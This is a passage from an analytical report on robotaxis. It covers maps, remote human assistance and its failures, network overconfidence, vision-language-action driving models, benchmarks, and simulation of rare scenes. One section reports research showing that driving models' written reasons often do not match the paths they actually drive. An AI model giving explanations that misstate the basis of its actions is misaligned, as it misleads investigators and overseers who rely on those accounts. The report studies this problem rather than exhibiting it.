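Defenders can reply that people depend on similar help. Road authorities paint lanes and put up warning signs because drivers do worse without them. Many places bar new drivers from driving late at night, which is an operating limit. London's taxi drivers spend years memorizing the city's streets to get a taxi license, and few people would take this as a sign that they don't understand driving.

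One way to tell a crutch from local knowledge is to take the help away. The taxi driver would be slower in Paris but would still drive safely. For a robotaxi, engineers could run the same software over the same streets with and without the map and count the mistakes. Waymo reports no such result in its two posts, but it does say that its model produces high-definition maps as one of its outputs. The model can therefore find lanes from sensor data at least to some extent, and its driving might suffer less without the stored map than critics expect.

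Maps can also help a network learn during training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that a network learns more efficiently if it must predict maps and objects as well as a path. A network that learns only from recorded driving may learn shortcuts, such as stopping whenever nearby cars stop, without learning to respond to what made them stop. A network that has learned to recognize lanes from a map may no longer need that map on the road.

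The other way to test how much a system depends on such help is to make the help wrong. A taxi driver who finds a familiar street dug up follows the cones and ignores what he remembers. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes, as a car would if it relied on its map instead of the cones. Waymo blamed poor recognition and misplaced priorities, so the map's role is unclear. Its engineers could test that role by replaying the incidents in simulation with the closed lanes deleted from the map.

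## How much remote human staff contribute

Maps and operating limits mostly help before a car reaches a strange scene. Once the car is there, a remote worker may help it through. Passengers rarely notice this help, so they may credit the software with a person's judgment.

### How a car gets help

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers questions sent by the car or suggests a path while the software keeps control. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. If the software can't determine with confidence which lane they close, it sends a question to Waymo's remote staff. The agent who responds can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it to see what led to the request, and view a 3D picture of what the software has detected.

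In the cone example, the agent would just confirm which lane is closed. An agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated scenes, propose a path. Meanwhile, the software keeps using its own sensor data and often works out the answer before the agent does.

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion from remote staff only when they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo's reply describes a case in which an agent suggested a path and the car held back because a cyclist was about to ride into it. If a car finds no safe way forward, it stops, and Waymo may send someone to drive it away.

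In remote driving, a person in another location steers, brakes or accelerates the car directly. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may do this on the road. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can take over a car that is stopped or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stranded car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

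Delay matters far more in remote driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 25 mph, a car travels 11 feet in that time. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up about half the total. Markey's office considers the longer delay a safety risk, but that objection is weak when a stopped car sends a question about cones, because the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene anyway.

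### The most help that Waymo's staff could give

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. They served 3,000 cars that drove more than 4 million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. These figures put a ceiling on the help a ride could have received:

70 agents × 24 hours × 7 days = 11,760 agent-hours a week

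11,760 hours ÷ 400,000 rides ≈ 1.8 minutes a ride

With about 43 cars to each agent, the staff cannot have been secretly driving the fleet. The true amount of help must also be well below 1.8 minutes, though how far below is unknown. Agents can answer within seconds only if some of them are waiting for work at any moment. The 70 staff also include a team that deals with collisions, police and towing, and some requests are only to check whether a car is clean or empty.

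In November 2023, shortly after losing its California permits, Cruise said that its cars had a remote assistance session about every four to five miles. Its chief executive at the time, Kyle Vogt, said that staff were assisting the cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. If Waymo's cars had requested help as often as Cruise's in February 2026, they would have made about 890,000 requests a week, and Waymo's agents would have had up to 48 seconds for each. Waymo's staffing alone therefore does not show that its cars needed less help than Cruise's. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen "materially", but gave no number.

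An average per ride can also make the staff's contribution look smaller than it is. If Waymo's cars met an unfamiliar scene once every 1,000 miles, and agents settled half of these scenes in 30 seconds each, the work would take only 17 agent-hours a week, about 0.1 percent of the ceiling. Yet people would be settling half of the scenes that test whether the software generalizes.

### Why the companies keep the rate secret

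All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the figures confidential and added that the raw number of requests was "not material", because its cars resolve a vast majority of them before an agent answers. That is a good reason to publish instead the share of requests in which a person's answer changed what the car did, which Markey had also asked for. May Mobility argued that comparing companies could mislead because they define these measures differently. That may be right, but comparing one company's figures from year to year would avoid the problem.

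The most useful detail comes from Motional, which disclosed that about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 helped cars around unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026, after the company had improved its cars' ability to change lanes and avoid obstacles, that share was about 6 percent. If other requests stayed equally common, requests about stationary obstacles fell by more than 99 percent. If other requests became ten times as common, the fall was still about 93 percent. This suggests that better general driving skills eliminated most requests of this kind, as Tesla and Wayve would predict. But the company gave no totals, and Markey's office notes that Motional's cars typically had a person aboard, who may have handled some obstacles without remote help.

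### Four conditions for safe help

Waymo compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. Koopman rejects this comparison, because he considers such staff essential. For software and staff to be safe together, he sets four conditions:

1. The car knows when to ask for help.
2. The assistant understands the scene, including what happened before the request.
3. The assistant has enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem.
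4. Assistants rarely make mistakes, because the car often has no way to catch them.

A remote assistant can take tens of seconds or more to understand a scene. After a collision, for instance, the assistant may need to find out whether something is under the tires, the question that mattered in the Cruise crash of 2023. The scenes that reach an assistant are also harder than usual, because they have already confused the software.

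### A wrong answer about a school bus

On January 12, 2026, a month after Waymo's school-bus recall, a Waymo car approached a school bus picking up children in Austin with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed while it was stopped, and nobody was hurt.

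The car behaved correctly until it got remote help. Every company had assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice, and his office says this case casts doubt on that. The software can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but when it requests help because its own evidence is unclear, it cannot use that evidence to check the answer. A company could make the car wait whenever its own estimate strongly contradicts the agent's answer, or ask two agents, but neither would help if the scene looked ambiguous to everyone.

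Markey's office also asked whether the agent had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither is a likely explanation, since the agent worked in the United States and the bus was standing still with its signals on. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

### When hundreds of cars ask at once

During the power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests about dark traffic lights faster than remote staff could answer them. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services in the state, that some signals were out by noon but the cars had no notable trouble with them until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above their usual volume. Cars that asked about a dark signal waited at the intersection until staff answered. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

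A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose 50 agents could each answer such a question in 30 seconds, for a total of 100 a minute. If 120 requests arrived every minute, the backlog would grow by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take three minutes to reach an agent.

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, though Waymo says some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people retrieved the car. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, officials at a later city hearing heard that at least three Waymo cars had obstructed emergency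 services, one of them delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes.

In Fortune (2025), Koopman called this an "operational management failure" and said the cars' software did not appear to have failed. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the incident showed the need to regulate how operators use remote staff. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, some robotaxis were also blocking others. Agents who help each car separately may not clear such a jam, because some cars have to move before others can.

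In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo defends itself by citing the large number of dark signals its cars crossed that day. But it does not report how many of those crossings an agent had confirmed, so the number does not reliably measure what the software could do alone. Waymo has since set up alerts for surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The marking works like a temporary note on the map. It gives the cars information that people or other systems gathered, but the networks themselves may be no better at judging a dark signal.

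The power cut also shows a limit on how much remote staff can help in rare situations. A company can staff for the average number of requests as long as its cars run into trouble at different times, but a storm, an earthquake or a power cut can put hundreds of them into the same unusual situation at once.

### Crashes under remote driving

Tesla's federal crash reports include five collisions that happened while a remote employee was driving the car, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays an analysis by the electric-car site Electrek. All five involved stationary objects, and the accounts mention no more than minor harm.

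| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

In the two earliest crashes, a safety monitor was also in the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In July 2025, the monitor could not get the car moving, and the remote employee who took over steered it into a fence. The published accounts don't give causes, but remote drivers may find it hard to judge distances on a video feed, which would fit crashes into stationary objects at low speed.

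Tesla had long asked regulators to black out the descriptions in its reports. Electrek (2026) notes that without a description, the Houston collision would look like a minor scrape by the automated system, although an employee was driving. These five crashes are therefore weak evidence of how well Tesla's software drives, but they do show that the car had reached a point where someone at the company thought a person should take over. Tesla has filed 36 crash reports but does not disclose how often its staff take over, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the five crashes came from 50 takeovers or 5,000.

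### Why a car may not know that it needs help

The school bus, the dark signals and Tesla's stuck cars all involved a request or a takeover. The harder problem is a car that carries on without asking for help because its software judges the way to be clear. In Austin, a Waymo car that an officer had stopped rolled forward once the officer was out of sight and the intersection looked clear.

Koopman regards this as a huge technical challenge, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in edge cases. His picture of training data as one cluster of dry roads and one of wet roads helps to explain why. Imagine a simple network that judges from a road's shininess, x, whether the road is wet. Ordinary dry roads have x = 0 and ordinary wet ones x = 1. Suppose training has led the network to compute a score, z = 6(x − 0.5), which it turns into a probability:

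P(wet) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

| Road | Shininess x | Score z | P(wet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damp | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Ordinary wet | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Sheet of ice | 2 | 9 | 99.99% |

The network's confidence is appropriately low for the damp road, which lies between the clusters, and highest for the ice, which was not in its training data. The score measures how far a road is from the dividing line between wet and dry, and an unfamiliar road can be very far from it. The probabilities of "dry" and "wet" must also add up to 100 percent, which leaves none for "something else". Larger networks use many more inputs, but their scores can also keep growing as a scene moves away from the training data.

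Training tends to make the problem worse. The usual error score keeps falling as the probability given to the right answer approaches 100 percent, so training keeps raising the network's confidence in examples it already gets right. Misplaced confidence in a rare scene barely raises the score, because the training data contain so few of those scenes.

Engineers can partly solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar scenes by training several networks separately and treating disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty, or by measuring how far a scene's vector lies from the vectors of training scenes. But networks trained on the same recordings may make the same mistake. A network that has never learned about fire hoses may also give a hose nearly the same vector as a painted line, so the scene would not appear new.

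Making the car more cautious also takes more staff time. Suppose each car judges 100 ordinary scenes per mile, or 400 million a week across Waymo's fleet in February 2026. If the cars needlessly ask for help in one scene in 1,000, answering these requests at 30 seconds each would take agents about 3,300 hours a week. At one scene in 100, it would take 33,000 hours, nearly three times the 11,760 available. The company therefore has to choose how unsure a car must be before it asks for help, and a threshold that keeps staffing affordable will let some mistakes through.

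Noticing a doubt is also not enough if the car acts anyway, as the Waymo car did that drove into floodwater in San Antonio.

### What a published rate would show

A single figure for how often a company's cars request remote help would be hard to interpret, because software designed to be cautious requests help more often than reckless software. Figures over several years would be much more useful, provided that the company also published the mistakes its cars made without requesting help.

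| Requests that changed the car's plan, per mile | Mistakes made without asking, per mile | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Falling | The software handles more scenes itself |
| Falling | Rising | The car has become overconfident |
| Rising | Falling | The car has become better at noticing doubt |
| Level | Level | Repairs no longer outpace new kinds of situation |

The company would need to report each city separately, because adding a difficult city may raise a fleet's rate of requests for remote help even while its software improves. If the software is gaining general skills, both this rate and the repair count should start lower in each new city than in the last comparable one.

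The reasons for the requests would also be informative. Agents already look at each scene, so they could label it, and those labels would form the log needed for a Good–Turing estimate. The estimate would still miss scenes in which the car did not request help.

California already collects a small part of this information. Its utilities commission requires driverless taxi companies to report every stop of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo released its count for the day of the power cut but claims that the data in its quarterly reports is confidential. Publishing those reports would show whether long stops are becoming less frequent per mile, though not how often a remote agent's quick answer prevented one.

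## Whether general knowledge from pretrained models helps in rare scenes

When a car sends a remote agent a question about a strange row of cones, the agent answers from general knowledge of what cones are for. Developers such as Waymo and Nvidia hope to put some of that knowledge into the car itself by starting from a pretrained model. Since 2025, researchers have collected thousands of rare scenes to test whether such models drive better in them.

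### How a vision-language-action model drives

A vision-language-action model is pretrained on images and text and then learns to output physical actions. It processes everything as tokens, small units such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image. In *Alpamayo-R1*, an encoder turns the camera images, the car's recent motion and any instruction, such as "turn left", into tokens. The model then writes a short reason for its decision, and a smaller network uses the scene and this text to produce a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, each with an acceleration and a curvature.

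Other models handle the last step differently. Some write the path out as text, and others pick movements from a fixed list, according to a comparison in *UniUGP* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company ByteDance.

Nvidia's researchers list what can still go wrong after imitation learning. The model may memorize common explanations, mention things that are not in the scene, or give a reason that its own path contradicts. The reinforcement learning that follows is meant to correct this. The model produces several answers to the same scene, each answer gets a reward r, and training gives more weight to answers with a higher advantage A:

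A = r − (average reward of the group)

The reward has three parts. Another AI model grades the written reason from 0 to 5 against a reference. A simple program gives 1 if the text and the path describe the same maneuver, and 0 otherwise. The third part depends on how smooth the path is, whether it hits anything, and how close it is to the recorded driver's.

General knowledge might help because most rare scenes call for an ordinary action, such as stopping. Recorded driving contains many stops but rarely links them to deep water, whereas text often does. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the example of a ball rolling into the street. A model that infers that a child may follow can slow down before one appears, even if its driving data included no such scene, but only if the inference affects the path.

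### Who decides what is rare

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) present KITScenes LongTail, a collection of 1,000 nine-second scenes recorded in southwestern Germany, in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. They picked road closures and accidents by hand, and also treated situations as rare if they were uncommon in nuScenes, an older research collection from Boston and Singapore. Night driving qualified because about 88 percent of nuScenes was recorded by day, and so did overtaking at more than 100 km/h, though many German drivers do both every week.

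Waymo's collection, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), comes from the company's own driving logs. The team used written rules and Gemini to find candidates in categories such as construction, debris and cyclists, and human reviewers discarded about 70 percent of them. The final collection has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, scenes that passed both the search and the review made up about 0.03 percent of the distance. If each scene lasted 20 seconds at 25 mph, a car would meet one about every 430 miles. Koopman's illustrative surprise comes once in a million miles, so the collection mostly represents the more frequent of the rare scenes.

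The clips in *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) come from the driving logs of Motional, a robotaxi company. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10 based on the front-camera video. People reviewed only the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 82 percent of them. The final collection has 20,000 clips. Hazards that Gemini missed could not get in, so the collection may favor scenes that language models already interpret well. The selection rule also required that something unusual had changed the car's behavior. This excluded cases where a car drove into a closed lane without reacting, which is one of the failures people most want to study.

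Models may also have trained on rare scenes like the ones they are tested on. Waymo provides 2,037 of its clips for training, and nuReasoning provides 17,000, so a good score on either collection may only reflect that training. Wagner and colleagues trained none of the models on their scenes, so their collection is a better test of generalization.

### Scores on recorded driving

In all three collections, a model receives a few seconds of a real drive and proposes a path for the next five seconds. The proposed path does not change the recording, so a small error cannot grow as ALVINN's drift did. The simplest score is the distance between the proposed path and the one the car took. This penalizes a model for passing a traffic island on the opposite side from the car, even if both sides are fine.

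Waymo tries to allow for several right answers. Raters score three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and a model earns the rating of a path it stays close to. If q is the model's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance, then

score = rating × 0.1^(max(q − 1, 0))

At 25 mph, a path may deviate by up to 4 meters along the road and 1 meter sideways after three seconds. A path 30 percent outside that tolerance gets half the rating. No path gets less than 4, so a crash can get the same score as a harmless maneuver that the raters did not include.

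Six entries from Waymo's public leaderboard, which was the basis of a 2025 challenge, compare as follows:

| Entry | Built on a language model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Yes | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.543 |

Poutine beat the best entry without a language model by 0.2 points, on a scale that in practice runs from 4 to 10. Part of that lead may come from its reinforcement learning, which used Waymo's score as the reward. Xu and colleagues suggest that language models make better use of extra driving data from other sources, but AutoVLA, which was trained on three data sets, scored lower than HMVLM, which was trained only on Waymo's clips. The table is weak evidence for language pretraining, because the scores of entries with and without language models overlap and the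 entries differ in many other ways.

Huang and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on a different question. They trained several versions of one model, nuVLA, on the same clips, and changed only the written reasoning that it had to learn along with the path. The score, out of 100, is a product:

score = collisions × staying on the road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × likeness to the recorded path)

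A higher "collisions" score means that a path avoids collisions better. Training on paths alone gave a score of 64.98. Adding descriptions of the scene, reasons for the decision, and judgments about alternative actions raised this to 73.09. The sub-score for staying on the road also rose, from 92.1 to 96.3, so the gain did not come only from copying the recorded path. This is good evidence that written reasoning is useful in training. But every version started from the same pretrained language model, so the experiment does not measure what pretraining added.

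### Closed-loop tests

A model's score on recorded driving is only a rough guide to how it drives when its actions affect what happens next. Wagner and colleagues checked their scoring method against a simulator and found a correlation of 0.59, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation in simulated driving. Plain distance from a recorded path did much worse, with a correlation of −0.45 (negative because a larger distance should mean worse driving).

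*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides driving between two small pretrained models. One interprets the scene and writes a detailed instruction, such as to brake quickly and edge right, and the other turns that instruction into a path. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 closed-loop simulated scenarios, SteerVLA scored 90.71 out of 100, against 85.94 for SimLingo, the best earlier model. On 11 scenarios that Gao and colleagues selected as rare, including construction zones and blocked intersections, its lead grew to 8.04 points.

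The gain is larger on rare scenarios, as we would expect if general knowledge helped there, but it comes from using language better, since SimLingo uses the same pretrained model. Splitting the job in two accounts for 2.87 points of the overall gain, and more detailed written labels account for the other 1.90. The driving data for both models also came from the simulator used for the test, and whether simulated scenes can stand in for real ones is a separate question.

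Nvidia reports that in closed-loop simulation, its model left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters than a version that outputs only a path. On difficult recorded scenes, its planning was up to 12 percent more accurate. These gains are relative, and the same model collided in more than half of the difficult simulated scenes in the OpenLongTail test. Nvidia also drove it on city streets, which showed that it runs in real time but could not show how it copes with rare events.

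Speed also matters, because a car keeps moving while its model generates text. Nvidia's model takes 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 25 mph travels less than 4 feet. A version of nuVLA that writes out its reasons before choosing a path takes 1.7 seconds, or 63 feet at the same speed, compared with 0.2 seconds when it skips that step. SteerVLA takes 2.5 seconds, or 92 feet. Its simulator requested a new decision every twentieth of a second, so the simulated traffic must have been paused while the model ran. Gao and colleagues had not tried to make the model faster, but they expect standard techniques to help.

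### Paths that ignore the stated reason

Wagner and colleagues checked whether each model's path matched what it wrote. For each scene, they extracted four actions from the model's text, one for steering and one for speed in each of two periods, and compared them with the path. They also scored the path. A path like the expert driver's scores 10, the right maneuver at the wrong speed 7, a reasonable path that ignores the instruction 4, and a crash 0. A path that resembles none of the reference paths scores 3.5, and jerky driving lowers the score by up to two points.

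| Model | Type | Score | Score with reasoning removed | Scenes in which the path matched all four stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | Driving, no written reasoning | 2.74 | – | – |
| UniAD | Driving, no written reasoning | 3.29 | – | – |
| DMAD | Driving, no written reasoning | 3.52 | – | – |
| AutoVLA | Driving, with reasoning | 3.13 | 3.30 | 29% |
| OneVL | Driving, with reasoning | 3.91 | 3.85 | 39% |
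| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving, with reasoning | 4.69 | 4.81 | 16% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving, with reasoning | 5.06 | 5.10 | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General-purpose | 3.57 | – | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General-purpose | 4.05 | – | 39% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General-purpose | 4.18 | – | 33% |

The last column somewhat overstates the mismatch, because one wrong action out of four is enough to fail a scene. Alpamayo 2 carried out 56 percent of its stated actions, which is still poor for models whose makers present the text as the basis for the decision.

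Wagner and colleagues then tested whether the text affects the path. Removing it hardly changed the scores of the four driving models. With the two Alpamayo models, they also raised the randomness of the text until it was nonsense, and the paths remained largely sensible. The network that draws the path can apparently get enough information directly from the camera images.

When the text and the path disagreed, the text was usually better. Wagner and colleagues used a simple formula for how a car moves to convert the stated actions into a path, which improved the scores of eight of the ten models they tested. AutoVLA's text was better in 86 percent of the disagreements. In such models, some useful knowledge about the scene appears in the text but not in the path. The Alpamayo models were the exception, as their text was better in fewer than half of the disagreements and following it lowered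 their scores.

Huang and colleagues improved nuVLA's driving by training it on written reasons, then switched the text off when they tested it, so their finding that written reasoning helps may not contradict these results. A version that wrote out its reasons before choosing a path scored 70.23, while one trained on the same kind of reasons without writing them out scored 70.91. Learning to predict reasons may force a network to pick out the details of a scene that matter, which it can then use to choose a path without writing them down. This is similar to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument that a network learns better if it also has to predict maps and objects.

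If so, leaving out the text during driving does little harm, but the text is also a poor record of why the car acted as it did. If the text gave a plan to slow for a flagger, a crash investigator could not assume that the flagger had affected the car's path.

### How much general knowledge reaches the path

General knowledge seems to carry over into physical action, but so far only weakly and imprecisely. The best evidence comes from the three general-purpose models in the German test. They had not been trained specifically to drive and received only a single front-camera image, the car's past path and an instruction, yet all three scored higher than UniAD, DMAD and Epona, which were built for driving. But their scores were near 4, which is typical of a safe path that ignores the instruction. Almost half of the instructions were to drive straight on, so a cautious path ahead may have been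 enough in many scenes.

The comparison is less clear among models built for driving. Alpamayo 2 is well ahead of UniAD, but AutoVLA is behind UniAD. The models also learned from different amounts of driving. Nvidia's public driving data set has 1,700 hours of recordings, according to Huang and colleagues, while nuScenes has 5.6 hours, so the Alpamayo models may do better because they had more driving data.

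Training on rare scenes still seems to matter more than general knowledge. Huang and colleagues trained one copy of nuVLA on ordinary driving from another data set, and it scored 52.63 on nuReasoning's rare scenes. UniAD, which has no language model but was trained on nuReasoning clips, scored 55.65. Different cameras and scoring methods may explain part of the gap.

Alpamayo 1.5, which also had no training on those clips, scored even lower, at 50.45, but it avoided collisions about as well as UniAD and stayed on the road almost as well. It lost most of its points for driving less like the recorded car, whose driving may have been just one of several good options. This result fits better with the idea that skills transfer, though Nvidia's large stock of driving data could again explain it.

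Huang and colleagues also asked models questions about the scenes, which helps show what models learn from general pretraining. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 69 percent of multiple-choice questions about where things are, but when it had to give a number, such as a distance, only 4 percent of its answers were within the tolerance. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model, reached 93 and 37 percent after training on nuReasoning. So a model can recognize that a cone is ahead on the left without being able to locate it well enough to steer around it. This fits Waymo's decision to pair its Gemini-based network with another that locates objects by lidar and camera.

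Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst at predicting where an action would lead, the skill that LeCun considers essential. It correctly answered 38 percent of the questions about alternative actions that Huang and colleagues had labeled safe, suboptimal or unsafe. Guessing would have scored 33 percent if each question offered those three labels. Training on examples of driving raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 47 to 83 percent, so most of its ability to judge these actions came from those examples and not from its general pretraining.

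A direct test would train two identical networks on the same recorded driving, one starting from a pretrained language model and the other from random parameters. It would then compare them in closed-loop tests on kinds of scene missing from the recordings. None of the experiments described here did this, so they do not measure how much general knowledge helps in such scenes.

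## Whether simulated rare situations can stand in for real ones

Recordings of driving contain few rare scenes on which to test a driving model. In the United States, a crash happens about once every 535,000 miles and only 0.064 percent of crashes involve a tree, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. At those rates, a tree crash happens about once every 840 million miles, roughly three times as far as Waymo's cars have driven without a driver. Engineers can stage such a crash in a simulator whenever they like, but how useful it is for training or testing the software depends on how the simulator produces the scene.

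### Why replaying a recording is not enough

Suppose a car slowed to let a van merge, and engineers replay the recording to test new software that does not slow down. The camera images still show the view from the original car's position, so within seconds the software is responding to images of a place the test car has already passed. The van also follows its recorded path and merges into the test car, so the test records a crash that a real van driver would probably have avoided.

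Many benchmarks solve only part of this problem. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that in the first version of NAVSIM, a widely used test, the software plans once and never sees the result. The second version gives it one follow-up view that depends on its first plan. *DriveE2E* (2025) lets the test car move freely through digital copies of 15 real intersections, but the other road users keep to their recorded paths.

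To measure how much the reactions of other drivers matter, Ghosh and colleagues ran each planner through their simulated work zones twice, first with traffic that replayed its recorded movements and then with traffic that could brake for the test car. The best planner's collision rate fell by about two-thirds, from 4.7 to 1.6 percent, when other drivers could respond.

Closed-loop simulation repairs both defects by repeating a cycle:

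1. The simulator produces the sensor data for the car's current position.
2. The driving software chooses a path.
3. A model of the vehicle calculates where the car ends up.
4. A traffic model moves the other road users, taking the car's new position into account.

The simulator then draws the scene from the new position and the cycle repeats, so small planning errors can grow as they do on a real road.

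### Rebuilding a recorded street in 3D

One way to produce the new view is to reconstruct the street. The usual technique, Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as a huge number of small, soft-edged blobs. Each has a position, size, orientation, opacity and a color that can vary with the viewing angle. A program draws the blobs as they would look from a recorded camera position, compares the result with the real photograph, and adjusts them to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the program can also draw the street from positions where there was no camera.

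*World Engine* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs vehicles and pedestrians separately from the road and buildings, so engineers can move or remove each one. AlpaSim, Nvidia's open-source simulator for researchers, also uses Gaussian splatting, according to Radiance Fields' *NVIDIA Unveils AlpaSim at CES*.

Reconstruction works best near the recorded path. If the recorded car's sensors never captured the far side of a parked truck, the program has no information about it, and the image gets worse as the simulated car drives around the truck.

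Ghosh and colleagues extended the method to ordinary dashcam videos, which cover many more places than any research fleet. Since GPS was too inaccurate, they matched the video frames with Google Street View images whose locations are known. On recordings with a known path, the typical position error was within 10 centimeters, although the whole scene could be several meters off on the map. They then replayed each human driver's path in the simulator. All the drivers had driven without incident, so a bad score probably meant a faulty reconstruction. Of 4,244 scenes, 2,201 passed.

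### Traffic that reacts

The simplest reactive traffic follows a rule, such as keeping a safe gap to the car ahead. These cars brake sensibly, but they do not hesitate, misjudge a gap or cut in. World Engine therefore adds a learned traffic model, which starts with random paths for all the surrounding vehicles and refines them in steps until they look like real driving. Different random starts produce polite, hesitant or aggressive drivers. Engineers can also steer the process toward near-collisions and turn one recorded scene into hundreds of variations.

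The World Engine researchers used these variations for reinforcement learning, with rewards for safety, comfort and progress. They started with a model that had learned from recorded driving, found scenes in the recordings that it would have failed, and trained it further in different ways. They then tested it in simulation on 288 difficult scenes from separate recordings. A run counted as a success if the car drove for four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

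| Further training | Success rate | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Recordings of ordinary driving | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Recordings of rare scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Interactive simulation of rare scenes | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Interactive simulation with learned traffic variations | 88.9% | 47.7 |

Recordings of rare scenes did not raise the success rate, but simulated versions did. This is good evidence that a car learns more from a scene that responds to its mistakes. The progress scores are a useful check because a car can avoid crashes by hardly moving, and the synthetic replays seem to have taught the model something close to that. The researchers also trained and tested the model in the same simulator, so part of the gain may come from adapting to that simulator's peculiarities.

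### Generating a scene from a prompt, a layout or an action

A generative world model is a network that produces the sensor data itself. It usually starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by previous frames and by instructions about what should happen next. It then adds the new frames to the old ones and repeats the process.

Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose generator of interactive environments from Google DeepMind, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can give it a driving action, for example to find out whether a car that yielded could safely have gone ahead. They can also change the layout by placing road users or setting the traffic lights, or ask in words for a scene such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

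Waymo says its model keeps a scene realistic on routes where a pure reconstruction would break down. But a generator fills in the unseen side of a parked truck with something plausible that may not match what was there, and such an error is harder to spot than a gap in a reconstruction. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) combines reconstruction and generation by giving its generator images of a reconstructed scene, so that the generator fills in only what the cameras missed.

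Wayve has been developing its GAIA generators since 2023. The first had 9 billion parameters and was trained on about 4,700 hours of British driving, according to The Engineer's *Wayve announces first generative AI model for autonomous driving*. *GAIA-2* (2025) added more detailed control over the scene. GAIA-3 followed in December 2025 with 15 billion parameters, according to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*. GAIA-3 can show the same scene through the cameras of a different vehicle, which is useful to Wayve because it sells software to several carmakers.

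Generating every image takes a lot of computation. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that produces six camera views and a matching lidar scan for up to a minute. On eight data-center processors it generates 2.3 frames a second, so a minute of driving at ten frames a second would take more than four minutes. *FlowSim* (2026) reduces the computation by skipping the images and predicting what the perception part of the driving network would have computed from them. In one test, its developers edited a car that had stopped at a red light so that it drove on, and the simulation adapted. But this method is a poor way to look for perception failures, because it only predicts how the perception part would respond to a strange object.

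### Training on synthetic rare scenes

*OpenLongTail* allows a direct comparison of real and synthetic data. The researchers further trained Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo R1 on different recordings and scored it on rare scenes in AlpaSim.

| Further training data | Score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen recordings | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random recordings and real rare ones | 0.764 | 0% |
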